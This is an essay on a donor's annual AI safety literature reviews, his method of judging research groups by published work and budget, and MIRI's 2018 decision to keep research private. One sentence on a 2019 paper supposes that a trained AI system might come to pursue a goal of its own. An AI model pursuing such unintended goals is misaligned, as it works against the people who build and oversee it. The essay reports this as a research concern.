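# Judging AI safety organizations for funding by their public research output

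## How Larks judged organizations by their published research, and why

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, including harm as severe as human extinction. During the 2010s, small nonprofits and university institutes funded by gifts and grants did much of this research, and donors had to choose among them.

Donors had little evidence of what AI safety groups had achieved. GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health, can estimate how many years of life a donation adds, and an investor can look at profits. An AI safety group is trying to lower the probability of a future disaster, and nobody can directly observe whether that probability has fallen. A donor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the papers a group has written or the word of somebody who knows its staff.

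Every December from 2016 to 2021, a donor writing under the name Larks published a long review of the year's AI safety research, choosing the papers himself and grouping them by organization. He compared his role to GiveWell's and, to some extent, to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. The analyst comparison explains more of what he did. Larks had a background in institutional investment, and he assessed research groups much as an analyst assesses companies, asking what each had produced and what it had cost.

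Others had already assessed single organizations. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work in the period, had reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and given it $500,000. MIRI was a Berkeley nonprofit, founded in 2000, that worked mainly on the mathematical theory of safe AI. Larks complained that the reviewers had not tried to compare a gift to MIRI with a gift to anyone else, and he set out to make such comparisons himself. In the comments on his first attempt, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, one reader wrote that this was "exactly the problem I've been debating recently", and another valued it as an overview of the research. A year later Larks gave another reason. Nick Beckstead then controlled funding at both Open Philanthropy and a smaller fund for long-term causes, and Larks thought highly of him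 but did not want the health of the field to depend on one person.

### From a year's papers to a donation

Larks began by gathering each organization's papers for the year, counted from December to November. Most had several authors from several institutions, so he had to decide which organization to credit. He generally followed the academic convention that the first author has done most of the work. He admired one 2016 paper but gave MIRI only partial credit for it, because its lead author had been at the Australian National University. He also counted each paper only once. In 2016 he had recommended MIRI partly on the strength of *Logical Induction*, a paper from that year on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because the same paper had impressed one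 reviewer, but Larks gave MIRI no further credit for it that year.

Then he read the papers. In 2016 he asked what each one added on particular questions and how replaceable it was, that is, whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Replaceability mattered a lot in that first year. Larks was more confident that research from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford would prove useful, because it addressed the problem more directly, and he thought AI might well develop in a way that left MIRI's mathematics with no application. But he believed that if MIRI did not do its work, nobody would. The two had spent similar sums, about $1.75 million at MIRI and $1.4 million at FHI. He gave to both and leaned toward MIRI.

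In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for avoiding simple metrics such as a count of papers, and supposed that he read the papers and formed "an informed sense of their relative quality". Flint was not an outsider, since he had helped check the first two reviews, but the reviews support his description. They contain a paragraph of summary and opinion on each of many papers, and no scores. Larks also didn't rely on peer review, which he thought was extremely bad at stopping weak work. He wrote that many published papers amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics".

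Larks then considered budgets. The clearest example is his 2018 comparison of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). Both studied a range of catastrophic risks and wrote mostly about strategy. Larks could not say that GCRI had produced less in total, and it had spent far less, so he donated to GCRI.

Comparing a group's output with its budget gives its average cost-effectiveness. To judge how urgently a group needed more money, Larks estimated its runway, the time it could operate on what it had, by dividing cash and pledged funding by the next year's budget. He disliked large reserves because the money could be paying for research now, at that charity or another, and because a charity with years of savings has less need to convince donors of its value. In 2018 he discounted appeals from groups that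 wanted more than a year of runway, and from 2019 he allowed about eighteen months. He reasoned that if charities want bigger reserves than donors think they need, a cautious charity will cut its activities to make its money last, donors will see a smaller operation that needs smaller reserves, and the cycle will repeat until the charity has no budget and the money has gone to groups that spend it faster. Larks did not mind this outcome, since more research would get done sooner. He called the runway figures "suggestive only" because organizations reported their finances in different ways.

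Finally, Larks weighed all this subjectively each year and donated accordingly. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote that he had "failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He printed his decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet and that anyone can undo in seconds. He did this because he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before they saw his.

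### Two decisions from 2019

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, works on machine-learning safety, especially on how a system can learn what people want by observing what they do. At the end of 2019 it had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020. At that rate it had roughly 2.2 years of runway, well past the eighteen months that Larks thought reasonable.

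Larks still donated to CHAI. In his encoded explanation, he acknowledged that its reserves might make funding somewhat less urgent and that a considerable part of its work dealt with near-term issues. But its research continued to impress him (he had called two of its papers that year excellent), and small donors had few other ways to fund technical safety research. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI also did excellent work, but a modest gift could not meaningfully support either.

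GCRI is the better test of judging output against budget, because its spending rose while its output fell. Its low cost had long been its main attraction. In 2017 it spent about $117,000, which Larks called "shockingly low considering their productivity". Spending rose to $140,000 in 2018 and $250,000 in 2019, when GCRI hired a second full-time employee but published less. Larks discussed three of its papers that year. One was mainly about AI, and the others were about catastrophic risk in general and the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids. GCRI told him that some work was about to appear and that it had put quality ahead of quantity.

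A mechanical rule would have dropped GCRI, but Larks did not. He wrote, in cipher, that its output had decreased in what should have been its year of growth, that he would still donate "in case this is just an unfortunate timing issue", and that he would definitely want to see more the next year. GCRI's earlier productivity had made him more patient, and its record also gave him a specific decline to be disappointed by. In the same paragraphs he declined to give to MIRI, which by then kept most of its results private.

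### The case for judging by published work

Larks first restricted himself to published articles in December 2016, and he explained this mostly as a way to limit his own work. He left out blog posts, outreach and conferences because there were "a lot of rabbit holes" and it was hard enough to get to the bottom of one. His remarks on CSER in the same review made a stronger case for judging organizations by their published work. CSER had existed for more than two years and had held many events, but its website listed no published research. Larks wrote that research could not have much influence if nobody outside the organization could read it, and that he could not evaluate an organization that produced such research. He urged CSER to publish even before peer review, so that donors could consider it.

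Larks gave fuller reasons in 2017. He thought papers were much easier to measure than outreach, and easier to credit because they have names on them. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, and several organizations might have claimed some of the credit, but an outsider could not tell how much each deserved. Larks also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would persuade them but popular or political campaigning would not. For related reasons he gave little credit to work on policy, and later to most writing on strategy.

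Larks was stricter at first about what counted as published than he was later. In 2017 MIRI pointed him to results on its own research forum as major achievements of the year. He treated them as work in progress and said he would wait for proper papers, because outsiders would otherwise find the work extremely hard to judge. By 2020 he was reviewing forum posts by MIRI's staff alongside other groups' papers, though he still required that outsiders be able to read the work.

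Larks worked mainly from public information because he thought it let readers verify most of what he wrote and was less biased than inside information, which "invariably favours those you are close to socially". He thought many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area instead followed a "Great Man theory of investment", in which the important thing is to find somebody very clever who understands the problem. He saw some merit in that, but worried that it would send too much money to skilled talkers and the funders' own friends, so he put more weight on historical results. Early on, he had raised a similar concern about Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. He remarked that one would normally hope analysts and subjects did not live in the same house, and he found the disclosures attached to the review "painful to read".

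Larks had personal ties to many of the organizations he reviewed. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, he had friends at many of the groups, and he showed them drafts of their sections. He disclosed all of this, and by 2021 he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with any organization in the review. These ties weaken the claim that his judgments were unbiased. They matter less to the other advantage of using published research, which is that readers who distrusted his opinion of a paper could read it themselves, whereas they could not check an opinion formed at a dinner. He admitted that his method missed much of the field's discussion, which took place in private documents he never saw.

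Judging by past work puts new groups at a disadvantage, because all their value lies in the future. Larks still thought it was right for donors without close ties to an organization, by analogy with finance. A start-up first raises money from people who know the founders. As it matures and its quality becomes easier to verify, it can raise more from less expert investors, and it may eventually sell shares to the public. Larks argued that research groups should be funded the same way. CHAI roughly followed this path. It opened in 2016 with over $5 million from Open Philanthropy and other institutions. Larks found no track record to judge, so he wished it luck but did not donate. In 2018 he reviewed its work in detail for the first time, was impressed by the quality and volume, and became a donor. But CHAI is a favorable example, because it had a famous founder and rich backers from the start.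 A new group that no insider knows has nobody to fund its first stage.

From 2018, Larks also argued that research helps the field grow, through what he called the "research flywheel". Researchers identify interesting problems, which draws in new people who want to help or simply can't resist a good puzzle. Researchers then solve some of the problems, which gives the field credibility and prestige and so draws in more people, and the process repeats. On this model, a published result is worth more than its content because it also helps recruit the people who will produce the next one, which an unpublished result can't do. Whether this recruitment is good for the field is a separate question, and Flint thought the model "completely wrong".

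### Limits that Larks admitted

A year is a short time in research, and Larks wrote each December that he hoped output did not vary too much from one year to the next. GCRI's record in 2019 shows how little a donor can learn from a single year of low output.

Larks valued technical papers, above all mathematics, far more than what he called "wordy" pieces on strategy, but as a non-expert he found the wordy pieces much easier to understand and evaluate. Of one MIRI paper in 2016 he wrote "I didn't really follow the maths", and from 2018 he told readers that he had not in general checked the proofs. Flint suspected that the problem went beyond one donor's lack of training. He wanted to fund research with "depth", meaning work that really advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI, but he had no idea how to tell quickly which papers had it. Even with years of hindsight, he found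 it extremely difficult to say which work from 2012 had moved the field forward. Publication lets an outside donor see that work exists and lets experts check it, but the donor's own judgment is weakest on the research that Larks most wanted to support.

Larks looked for ways to tie money more closely to results. In 2016 he had argued for funding organizations rather than individual researchers, because that helped to keep the organizations accountable. In 2018, again in cipher, he announced that he would also start giving to individuals retrospectively, for useful work they had already done. He thought it suboptimal that a researcher usually either has a job or does not, and that the funder pays in advance for uncertain output. His grants would have no application process and no requirement except to have produced something good. He likened the idea to impact certificates, a scheme in which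 people who have done something beneficial can later sell the credit for it to a funder. Under such a plan the researcher, rather than the donor, has to predict whether the work will prove useful, and has to cover living expenses until any payment arrives.

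## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep research private, and Larks's refusal to donate

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would no longer share most of what it discovered. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results would stay inside the organization unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Larks had donated to MIRI for years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would do it, but that December he had very little new work to read.

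MIRI had been moving toward private research for almost two years. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* described some exploratory projects that it would keep private at least until late 2017, and predicted fewer new public results than in 2015 or 2016. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the organization had withheld more and more of its results since early 2017, though it still posted some on a public forum. Larks had understood that the private research would mostly add to MIRI's existing programs, and he had not expected nearly everything to become secret.

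### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, signed the 2018 post, which several colleagues helped write. He said he was explaining his beliefs, not offering an argument that would persuade any rational person. His explanation depends on the kind of research MIRI did, which it called deconfusion. Soares defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, when he was ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians developed, and he was no longer confused. MIRI hoped to do the same for questions such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen task.

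MIRI kept its research private partly to work faster. Its staff feared that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe and did not know how long they had, so they wanted to spend their time on new research rather than on explaining and defending old research. They had emphasized this much less in 2017, when they mentioned the effort of writing papers in a footnote and thought the benefits would often outweigh it. By 2018 they had also concluded that most safety research elsewhere was partly an attempt to persuade people or build the field, and that MIRI would do more good by working directly on the central problems.

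Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's current research to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed these discoveries in a few equations, and Soares said that most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. Even MIRI's finished work had few users. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, the 2016 result that had impressed both Larks and Open Philanthropy, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose. But the Faraday example does not fit a policy of secrecy well, because by Soares's own account Maxwell got to his equations by reading Faraday.

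Soares also argued that privacy would make researchers more willing to explore ideas. MIRI's staff knew that an insight about safety might help somebody build more powerful AI, perhaps years later. Soares wrote that many of them therefore flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked through. They reported that they could think more freely, and that their brainstorming went further, at closed retreats where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy they could discuss an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, and people can feel freer without having better ideas. David Manheim described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case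 it gives somebody the idea. He was commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to Soares's post from the forum LessWrong.

MIRI's remaining reason for keeping research private was its worry that its insights might be infohazards, meaning information whose spread could cause harm, because they could speed up progress in AI generally. Soares contrasted two pieces of mathematics. One is interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number, and an operation such as a square root takes in two bounds and returns two bounds. This guarantees that the rounding error is no larger than the user assumes, but it doesn't make calculations faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible, since other developers could use them to make their systems safer but not more powerful.

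Probability and statistics, by contrast, were central to the discovery of machine learning, even though probability theory cannot by itself identify a cat in a photograph and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. A good theory of how to direct an AI system might likewise open new ways to build stronger ones, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance whether an idea would do this. He therefore favored delay, possibly a very long one. He granted that the risk would matter less if advanced AI was already close, because a new theory would have little time to affect how people built it. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI arrived soon.

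### What MIRI expected secrecy to cost

Soares listed five drawbacks of keeping research private. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, it would do less to speed up other people's work, and it would get less useful criticism from outside. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Fundraising would be harder too, because prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about the effect on other researchers' progress. It expected to face the other three drawbacks more or less in full.

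MIRI could accept losing some donors partly because it needed them less. Soares wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that funding had since become less of a constraint.

That winter, MIRI (2018) asked for $500,000 to close the gap between the about $4.3 million it had already raised that year and the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019. MIRI (2019) reported that 348 donors had given $951,817 in five weeks. The policy did not immediately drive away most of MIRI's supporters, although the total cannot show how much they would have given without it.

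### Larks's response

Larks accepted much of MIRI's case. He thought AI safety had enough infohazards that secrecy might be necessary, and that MIRI was in exactly the sort of situation where one would expect to need it. He was not sure that anyone was much better placed than MIRI to do secret research if it was needed to prevent a disaster. He also recognized something like Soares's point about inhibition. He observed that business people no longer put sensitive information in email, and that researchers who expect to disclose everything might similarly avoid risky subjects.

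This left donors in a bad position either way. Refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a financial incentive to reveal dangerous ideas, but if donors fund anyone who says their work is vital and must stay secret, charlatans can take advantage of them. Larks wondered in passing whether it was even wise to publicize that someone else was doing secret research.

Larks could think of several reasons for silence besides infohazards. A group might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, its members might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be hiding wrongdoing. He did not accuse MIRI of any of these, and he thanked its staff for being generous with their time. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important, but that talented and reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless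 projects. Self-deception is the hardest of the three to rule out, because honest and clever people can deceive themselves and would give a donor the same assurances as people who had made progress.

That year he also saw some evidence that isolation was harming MIRI's work. Two academic philosophers had criticized functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks found most of their criticisms of the theory unconvincing, but he agreed that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. He suspected that secrecy had made this kind of mistake more likely.

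Larks also worried that if a leading group hid its best work, AI safety would look unproductive and talented newcomers would go elsewhere. Some readers of MIRI's post on LessWrong had similar concerns. Ben Pace thought that the policy made sense for MIRI's own research but was a very bad strategy for building the field. Donald Hobson pointed out that somebody who might join MIRI in five years would want to be reading its work now. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, feared spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

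### How much silence should lower a donor's confidence

Larks did not put numbers on his doubts, but an invented example can show what they depend on. Suppose a donor is considering 100 research groups and thinks 60 are productive. Publication is normal, so in any given year only 10% of the productive groups publish nothing, compared with 70% of the unproductive ones. The donor would then expect six productive groups and 28 unproductive ones to publish nothing. If she knows only that a group has published nothing that year, the chance that it is productive falls from 60% to 6/34, or about 18%.

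Now suppose that every group has a secrecy policy like MIRI's. Productive groups publish nothing 90% of the time, and unproductive ones 95% of the time. There are now 54 silent productive groups and 38 silent unproductive ones, so a silent group has a 54/92, or about 59%, chance of being productive, and the donor learns almost nothing from its silence. Even three silent years in a row would lower her estimate only to about 56%, if each year's silence were independent.

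But groups choose whether to be secret, and that choice may be evidence. Suppose that all 40 unproductive groups adopt the policy, since it hides their failure, and only half of the productive ones do. Among groups with the policy, 27 productive ones and 38 unproductive ones are silent, so the productive share of silent groups drops to 27/65, or about 42%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the decision to adopt the policy rather than the silence that follows. MIRI's reasoning suggests the opposite pattern, because a group with powerful ideas has more to hide. If productive groups were twice as likely as unproductive ones to adopt the policy, the share would rise to about 74%.

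The donor's starting opinion matters at least as much. If unproductive groups are twice as likely to choose secrecy, as assumed above, a donor who began 90% confident in a group would still be 81% confident after a silent year, while one who began at 30% would end at about 17%. The dispute therefore depends on how much a donor already trusts the group and on which sort of group tends to choose secrecy. Someone who has worked with MIRI's researchers and someone who knows them only from papers could reasonably disagree about a donation even if they agreed about everything else.

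The example treats the proportion of bad groups that choose secrecy as fixed, but donors can change it. If donors readily fund secretive groups, secrecy becomes more attractive to groups with nothing to show. This is Larks's worry about charlatans, and it gives donors some reason to refuse even a secretive group that they think is probably good.

### Ways to fund secret work

Larks considered a few arrangements that might let donors support research they could not read. The first required researchers of impeccable character who followed strict moral rules that the donor understood and trusted. He did not think MIRI met this condition, but he did not think many other organizations did either, and said this counted against MIRI only if one had held it to a higher standard. He did not explain why he wanted people who followed rules. Perhaps he worried that a researcher who judges actions only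 by their consequences might think it right to mislead donors if humanity's survival seemed to depend on the money. Good character also would not stop researchers from honestly deceiving themselves.

A more practical arrangement was for the largest donors to read the secret work, check that it was worth supporting, and either vouch for it to small donors or fund it all themselves. If the large donors were competent judges, they could detect a lack of progress as well as dishonesty. But small donors would have to trust them, and Larks already worried that relying on inside information favors one's friends. He knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, though he joked that MIRI might be keeping one secret from him.

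Larks also asked whether employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping quiet about infohazards, but he gave no reason to rely on this. Such leaks would reveal only what staff recognized as wrong, so employees who sincerely believed in a fruitless project would have nothing to leak. When Larks returned to the subject in 2019, he repeated only the remedy of having trustworthy researchers, and he again thought that MIRI did not meet that condition.

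### Larks's decisions from 2018 to 2021

In his encoded conclusion for 2018, Larks said that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI that year because of its lack of disclosure. His second reason was MIRI's finances. MIRI had a larger budget than any other organization he reviewed, except perhaps FHI, and it reported enough reserves for about a year and a half, when Larks thought a year was enough.

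In 2019 he refused again in almost the same words, even though MIRI had published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he called an excellent paper. It describes how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal of its own. He again cited MIRI's large budget, now about $6.8 million for the coming year, but no longer mentioned its reserves. They would last about 17 months, within the 18 he now allowed. In the same review he donated to CHAI, which had a smaller budget but a longer runway. This suggests that MIRI's decision to keep research private was the main obstacle and that its finances alone would not have ruled it out.

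MIRI said in its account of 2019 that progress had been slower than it expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organization is or how keen it is to sell itself. He was as suspicious of modest reports as of boastful ones.

In 2020 he was warmer, writing that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the small amount it released was strong. But he still couldn't support a large organization that had gone many years without tangible evidence of results. On the invented figures above, that lack of evidence would hardly count against a group with a secrecy policy. But as the years pass, the group's older achievements become a less reliable guide to its current work, and an outside donor has nothing newer to go on.

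By the end of 2021 MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, after some large gifts of cryptocurrency, and was not running a fundraiser. It had also announced that its main private projects had been disappointing. Larks wrote that he had never given MIRI much credit for the secret program, so the news did not significantly change his opinion. He still thought there were strong arguments for nondisclosure and found MIRI very difficult to evaluate. He did not name MIRI in his encoded explanation that year, but he complained there that some organizations did not disclose enough for him to judge them.

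Larks gave his money that year to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees include individual safety researchers. He wrote that the fund's public disclosure had also been weak, but that what it had shared with him privately was adequate.

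## The case for funding private, strategic and policy work

Larks's method could miss an organization's value if the organization kept its best results private or did useful things that never became papers. Several readers of his reviews, and some of the people he reviewed, thought he was missing value in one of these ways.

### Trusting MIRI's judgment

When Larks declined to donate to MIRI for the second time, in 2019, a MIRI supporter replied in the comments on LessWrong. He had endorsed donating to MIRI for years because he trusted its broader thinking about why advanced AI was dangerous and which problems needed solving. He found most of its papers confusing and could not see how they fitted together. But he had read a lot of the broader thinking and thought it coherent, and it had led MIRI to recognize the danger while academia, in his view, was slow and confused. He therefore expected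 MIRI to act sensibly in areas he understood less well. He first felt he understood the purpose of the technical research in late 2018, when MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts on how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

He also doubted that secrecy had deprived MIRI of much outside scrutiny, because its published work had received so little. He recalled that MIRI had once written a large batch of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, and that almost nobody read them or built on them. A few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, did engage with the work, but they mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. He thought they could hardly have become more negative unless they could prove it would fail.

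Larks had suggested that silence might hide a lack of results. The supporter replied that MIRI had been just as cautious when it clearly had results, taking almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. Larks himself knew of something MIRI had withheld in 2010 and, as far as he knew, never released. In the invented example above, the group's decision to adopt a secrecy policy lowered the donor's confidence far more than the silence that followed. But if MIRI had long been secretive, its 2018 policy is less likely to have been adopted to hide failure, and a donor should end up about as confident as she began.

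But the history cannot show that MIRI had new results to hide. The supporter mentioned one, Soares's unpublished solution to an early version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system can trust a successor that reasons the same way. The supporter was sure Soares was telling the truth, but donors who didn't know Soares had no evidence except his word.

The best reply to the supporter is that he was relying on impressive people, which Larks distrusted. The supporter's trust came from years of public writing that any donor could read, not from private friendship. But Larks worried about overfunding skilled rhetoricians as well as friends, and a donor who judges a group by its essays may overfund good writers. Seeing a danger early is also a different skill from solving it. Larks moved some way toward the supporter's position. By 2020 he saw "a lot of merit" in betting on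 people, and he had begun to ask organizations whether anyone significant had joined or left. He found them far more willing to tell him about arrivals than departures. He still thought that even donors with close personal knowledge should give more weight to past results, to help overcome their biases.

Besides judgment, the supporter depended heavily on MIRI's annual reports about itself and its few explicit results to tell how the research was going from year to year. He wanted MIRI to write up at least some clear results over the next three or four years, because he feared that otherwise he would learn after five years that it had long been coming to think the research was doomed. Larks gave the annual reports little weight. The supporter found MIRI's admission of slow progress more reassuring than a cheerful report would have been, but mainly because he already believed that its leaders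 cared about saying things that were literally true.

He also conceded that secrecy was bad for public discussion and would damage long-term coordination, though he teased Larks for worrying, in consecutive paragraphs, that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding the field's best. Both worries are reasonable for a donor who cannot see the research, since she may be wasting her money on poor work or other researchers may be missing good work.

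### Private research as overhead

A MIRI-funded researcher made a narrower objection to the same review. The researcher, who published nearly everything, agreed that it was fair to judge organizations only by their public output, but argued that a donor can do this even when an organization also has private output, so a secrecy policy need not disqualify it. The researcher compared private work to management overhead. All else equal, a donor would prefer that none of her money went to administration, but a charity with high overhead may still do more good per dollar than one with low overhead.

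On this view, the donor counts the cost of private research but assumes it produces nothing. Suppose one group spends $6 million a year, half of it on private work, and another spends $3 million and publishes everything. If their public work is equally valuable, the second group is twice as cost-effective. The donor should still choose the first if its public work is more than twice as valuable. She doesn't have to judge claims about private work, so a charlatan gains nothing by claiming secret breakthroughs. But the rule doesn't solve the other half of Larks's dilemma, because a group that gets credit only for published work still has a financial reason to publish an idea it thinks is dangerous.

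Larks had already reasoned this way about another organization in 2018, when he noted with some surprise that the Global Priorities Institute, a group of mostly philosophers at Oxford, let its staff spend half their time on outside projects. He considered whether this halved its cost-effectiveness, but he reduced the penalty because one of the outside projects had produced a very good paper, and he did not treat the arrangement as a reason to refuse funding.

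Larks was stricter with MIRI, which he turned down in 2019 because of its lack of disclosure, despite admiring *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That seems like a ban on funding undisclosed work, and the researcher was right to object to it. Yet Larks would probably have made the same decision if he had treated the private work as overhead. MIRI spent $6 million that year, and he reviewed two papers under its name. CHAI spent $2 million, and he reviewed five papers and a book, including the two papers he called excellent. Counting papers is a crude measure, and researchers at both groups also contributed to work that Larks credited elsewhere. But MIRI's public work would have had to be three times as valuable as CHAI's to match it per dollar, and nothing he wrote suggests that he thought it was. The researcher's rule would make more difference to a group that kept only a small part of its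 work private.

### Depth and the pressure to look productive

Larks liked published research partly because it brings the field prestige and so attracts new people. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint argued that this kind of growth would by default make deep research harder. He compared the field to a company or a large codebase, where growth surrounds each person with more and more noise. Nothing formally stops anyone from ignoring the noise and doing important work, but most people find that very difficult. Flint thought even the famous large companies, which he considered extreme successes in this respect, were dismal places for important work. He accepted that AI safety had to grow, but he wanted funders to aim for depth, with growth as an unfortunate by-product.

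A commenter named Linda thought that Flint exaggerated the noise. Somebody at MIRI had told her that he essentially did not read other people's work, and she believed this was normal among people who wanted to do deep research. She thought the constant pressure to publish was mainly what kept academics from such research. Her point challenges Larks more directly than Flint's does, because a donor who rewards each year's papers adds to that pressure.

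Linda also favored helping people who already wanted to work on AI safety. She worried more about researchers who might join because the field had become interesting and fashionable, and then divert it from its purpose. But she didn't know how to keep them out, since the field needed to be respectable and respectability would attract them. Flint replied that he would gladly help anyone who wanted to contribute, whatever their skill. He objected to recruiting people through prestige because it draws in those who don't much care about the problem and tempts those who do to pursue prestige instead. Linda mostly agreed, but pointed out that some people with good motives might stay away until the work was socially acceptable.

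GCRI's experience shows how an annual comparison can penalize depth. Adam Gleave won a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. He gave some of the money to GCRI and recommended that it focus more on quality and less on quantity. Larks reported this advice in 2018 and found it plausible, and GCRI told him it had made changes in response. Its output fell the next year, which disappointed Larks. He may have been right to be disappointed, since he did not find that the papers had improved, but an organization that takes such advice will look worse until its better papers appear.

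Larks's dislike of large reserves could add to the pressure. One commenter on the 2019 review argued that groups with small reserves are more likely to do things that look impressive in the short term, even if their real work suffers. This can happen even if no group changes its behavior, because those that don't try to impress donors are less likely to survive on small reserves. Seth Baum, who ran GCRI, added that insecure funding might deter senior people with families and mortgages.

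Larks's move from a one-year limit on reserves to eighteen months began with a comment in 2018. The commenter pointed out that a charity with a year's reserves and one annual fundraising drive would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks answered that such a charity could fail to raise any money and still survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. He then conceded that this was unfair to those donors.

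None of this gives a donor much reason to prefer private research. If experts cannot tell after several years which papers were deep, a donor who cannot read the work is in a worse position. People can also reassess published work later, which Larks's plan to reward researchers retrospectively depended on. Flint's argument better supports patience and judging several years of work together. He was also unsure that money could buy depth. He wrote that after twenty years, the field had neither solved the alignment problem nor found a way to turn large sums into a solution.

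### Strategy and policy work

Larks did not always insist on papers. In 2019 he planned to donate to Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit testing whether people and AI systems could solve hard problems by breaking them into small steps that can be understood separately. Ought did not focus on publishing papers, and in 2018 Larks had admitted that he understood its work less well than other groups'. But it was doing technical safety research, and he thought small donors had few chances to fund that directly.

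He was much less willing to fund research on strategy, meaning how AI development is likely to go and what people should do about it. He had found such work helpful at first, but by 2018 fewer pieces were changing his views. From 2019 he also suspected that people in the field would write some of it anyway, and that a donation would therefore add little. He made an exception for pieces that compared technical approaches.

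He also objected to policy work because he thought some of it did harm. He believed that governments mostly act on the advice and lobbying of experts on technical subjects, so they would pass no useful AI policy until leading machine-learning researchers agreed that it was needed. Campaigning for regulation might prevent that agreement by making researchers feel attacked. Researchers who came to see safety law as a burden to evade would be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily, and the law itself might not work. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public was probably harmful on balance.

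Larks could think of only one field, nuclear power, whose scientists were fairly happy with strict safety rules, and he noted that many of the people who first raised concerns there were scientists. Baum, whose father had been an engineer in the industry, replied that many of its scientists and engineers were not happy with the rules. He suggested recombinant DNA research as a better example of scientists accepting regulation. Baum agreed that expert support was important, but he thought voters still paid little attention to AI in 2019, which left informed specialists more room to influence policy. He added that much policy tries to coordinate standards or set directions for a field and does not restrict anyone. Larks's argument is strong against public campaigns for regulation but much weaker against quiet policy work of this sort.

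Flint basically agreed with Larks on both subjects, but he distinguished between advising policymakers directly, which he thought was helpful, and publishing about policy, which he saw little reason to do. The main purpose of publishing would be to reach a wide audience, and he thought that might turn AI researchers against the cause. If he was right, a donor who reads only published work will miss the most useful policy work.

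One reader told Flint that strategy research can give an overview of the field that is harder to get while exploring it. Flint replied that he thought such research was important, and that some early work by Nick Bostrom and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been extremely useful. But he said most of what he read did not enlighten him, because strategy research was hard to do well. That is a reason to be selective about strategy papers, and Larks was already reading them one by one. In 2018 Larks called FHI's research agenda for AI governance potentially very valuable for readers who were highly concerned about the subject.

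The comparison between CSER and GCRI that year is a test of how well his method handled this kind of organization. Larks had preferred GCRI for its low cost, $140,000 against about $1 million at CSER. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, replied in the comments that CSER had hired its first postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. They began to complete papers during 2017, and most of these then went through journal peer review. He therefore considered 2018 output a better guide to CSER's normal rate than earlier years, and he expected more in 2019. He also listed 14 publications from the period that the review had not covered.

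The missing papers do not overturn Larks's decision. Ó hÉigeartaigh labeled only two of the 14 as AI papers, and four were about wildlife or the environment. CSER's work would also have had to be about seven times as valuable as GCRI's to match it per dollar. But the delay between hiring and publication is a problem for the method. A growing institute pays new researchers now and publishes their papers years later, so comparing one year's output with that year's budget makes it look less productive than it is. Larks had acknowledged that timing might explain some of CSER's weak early record.

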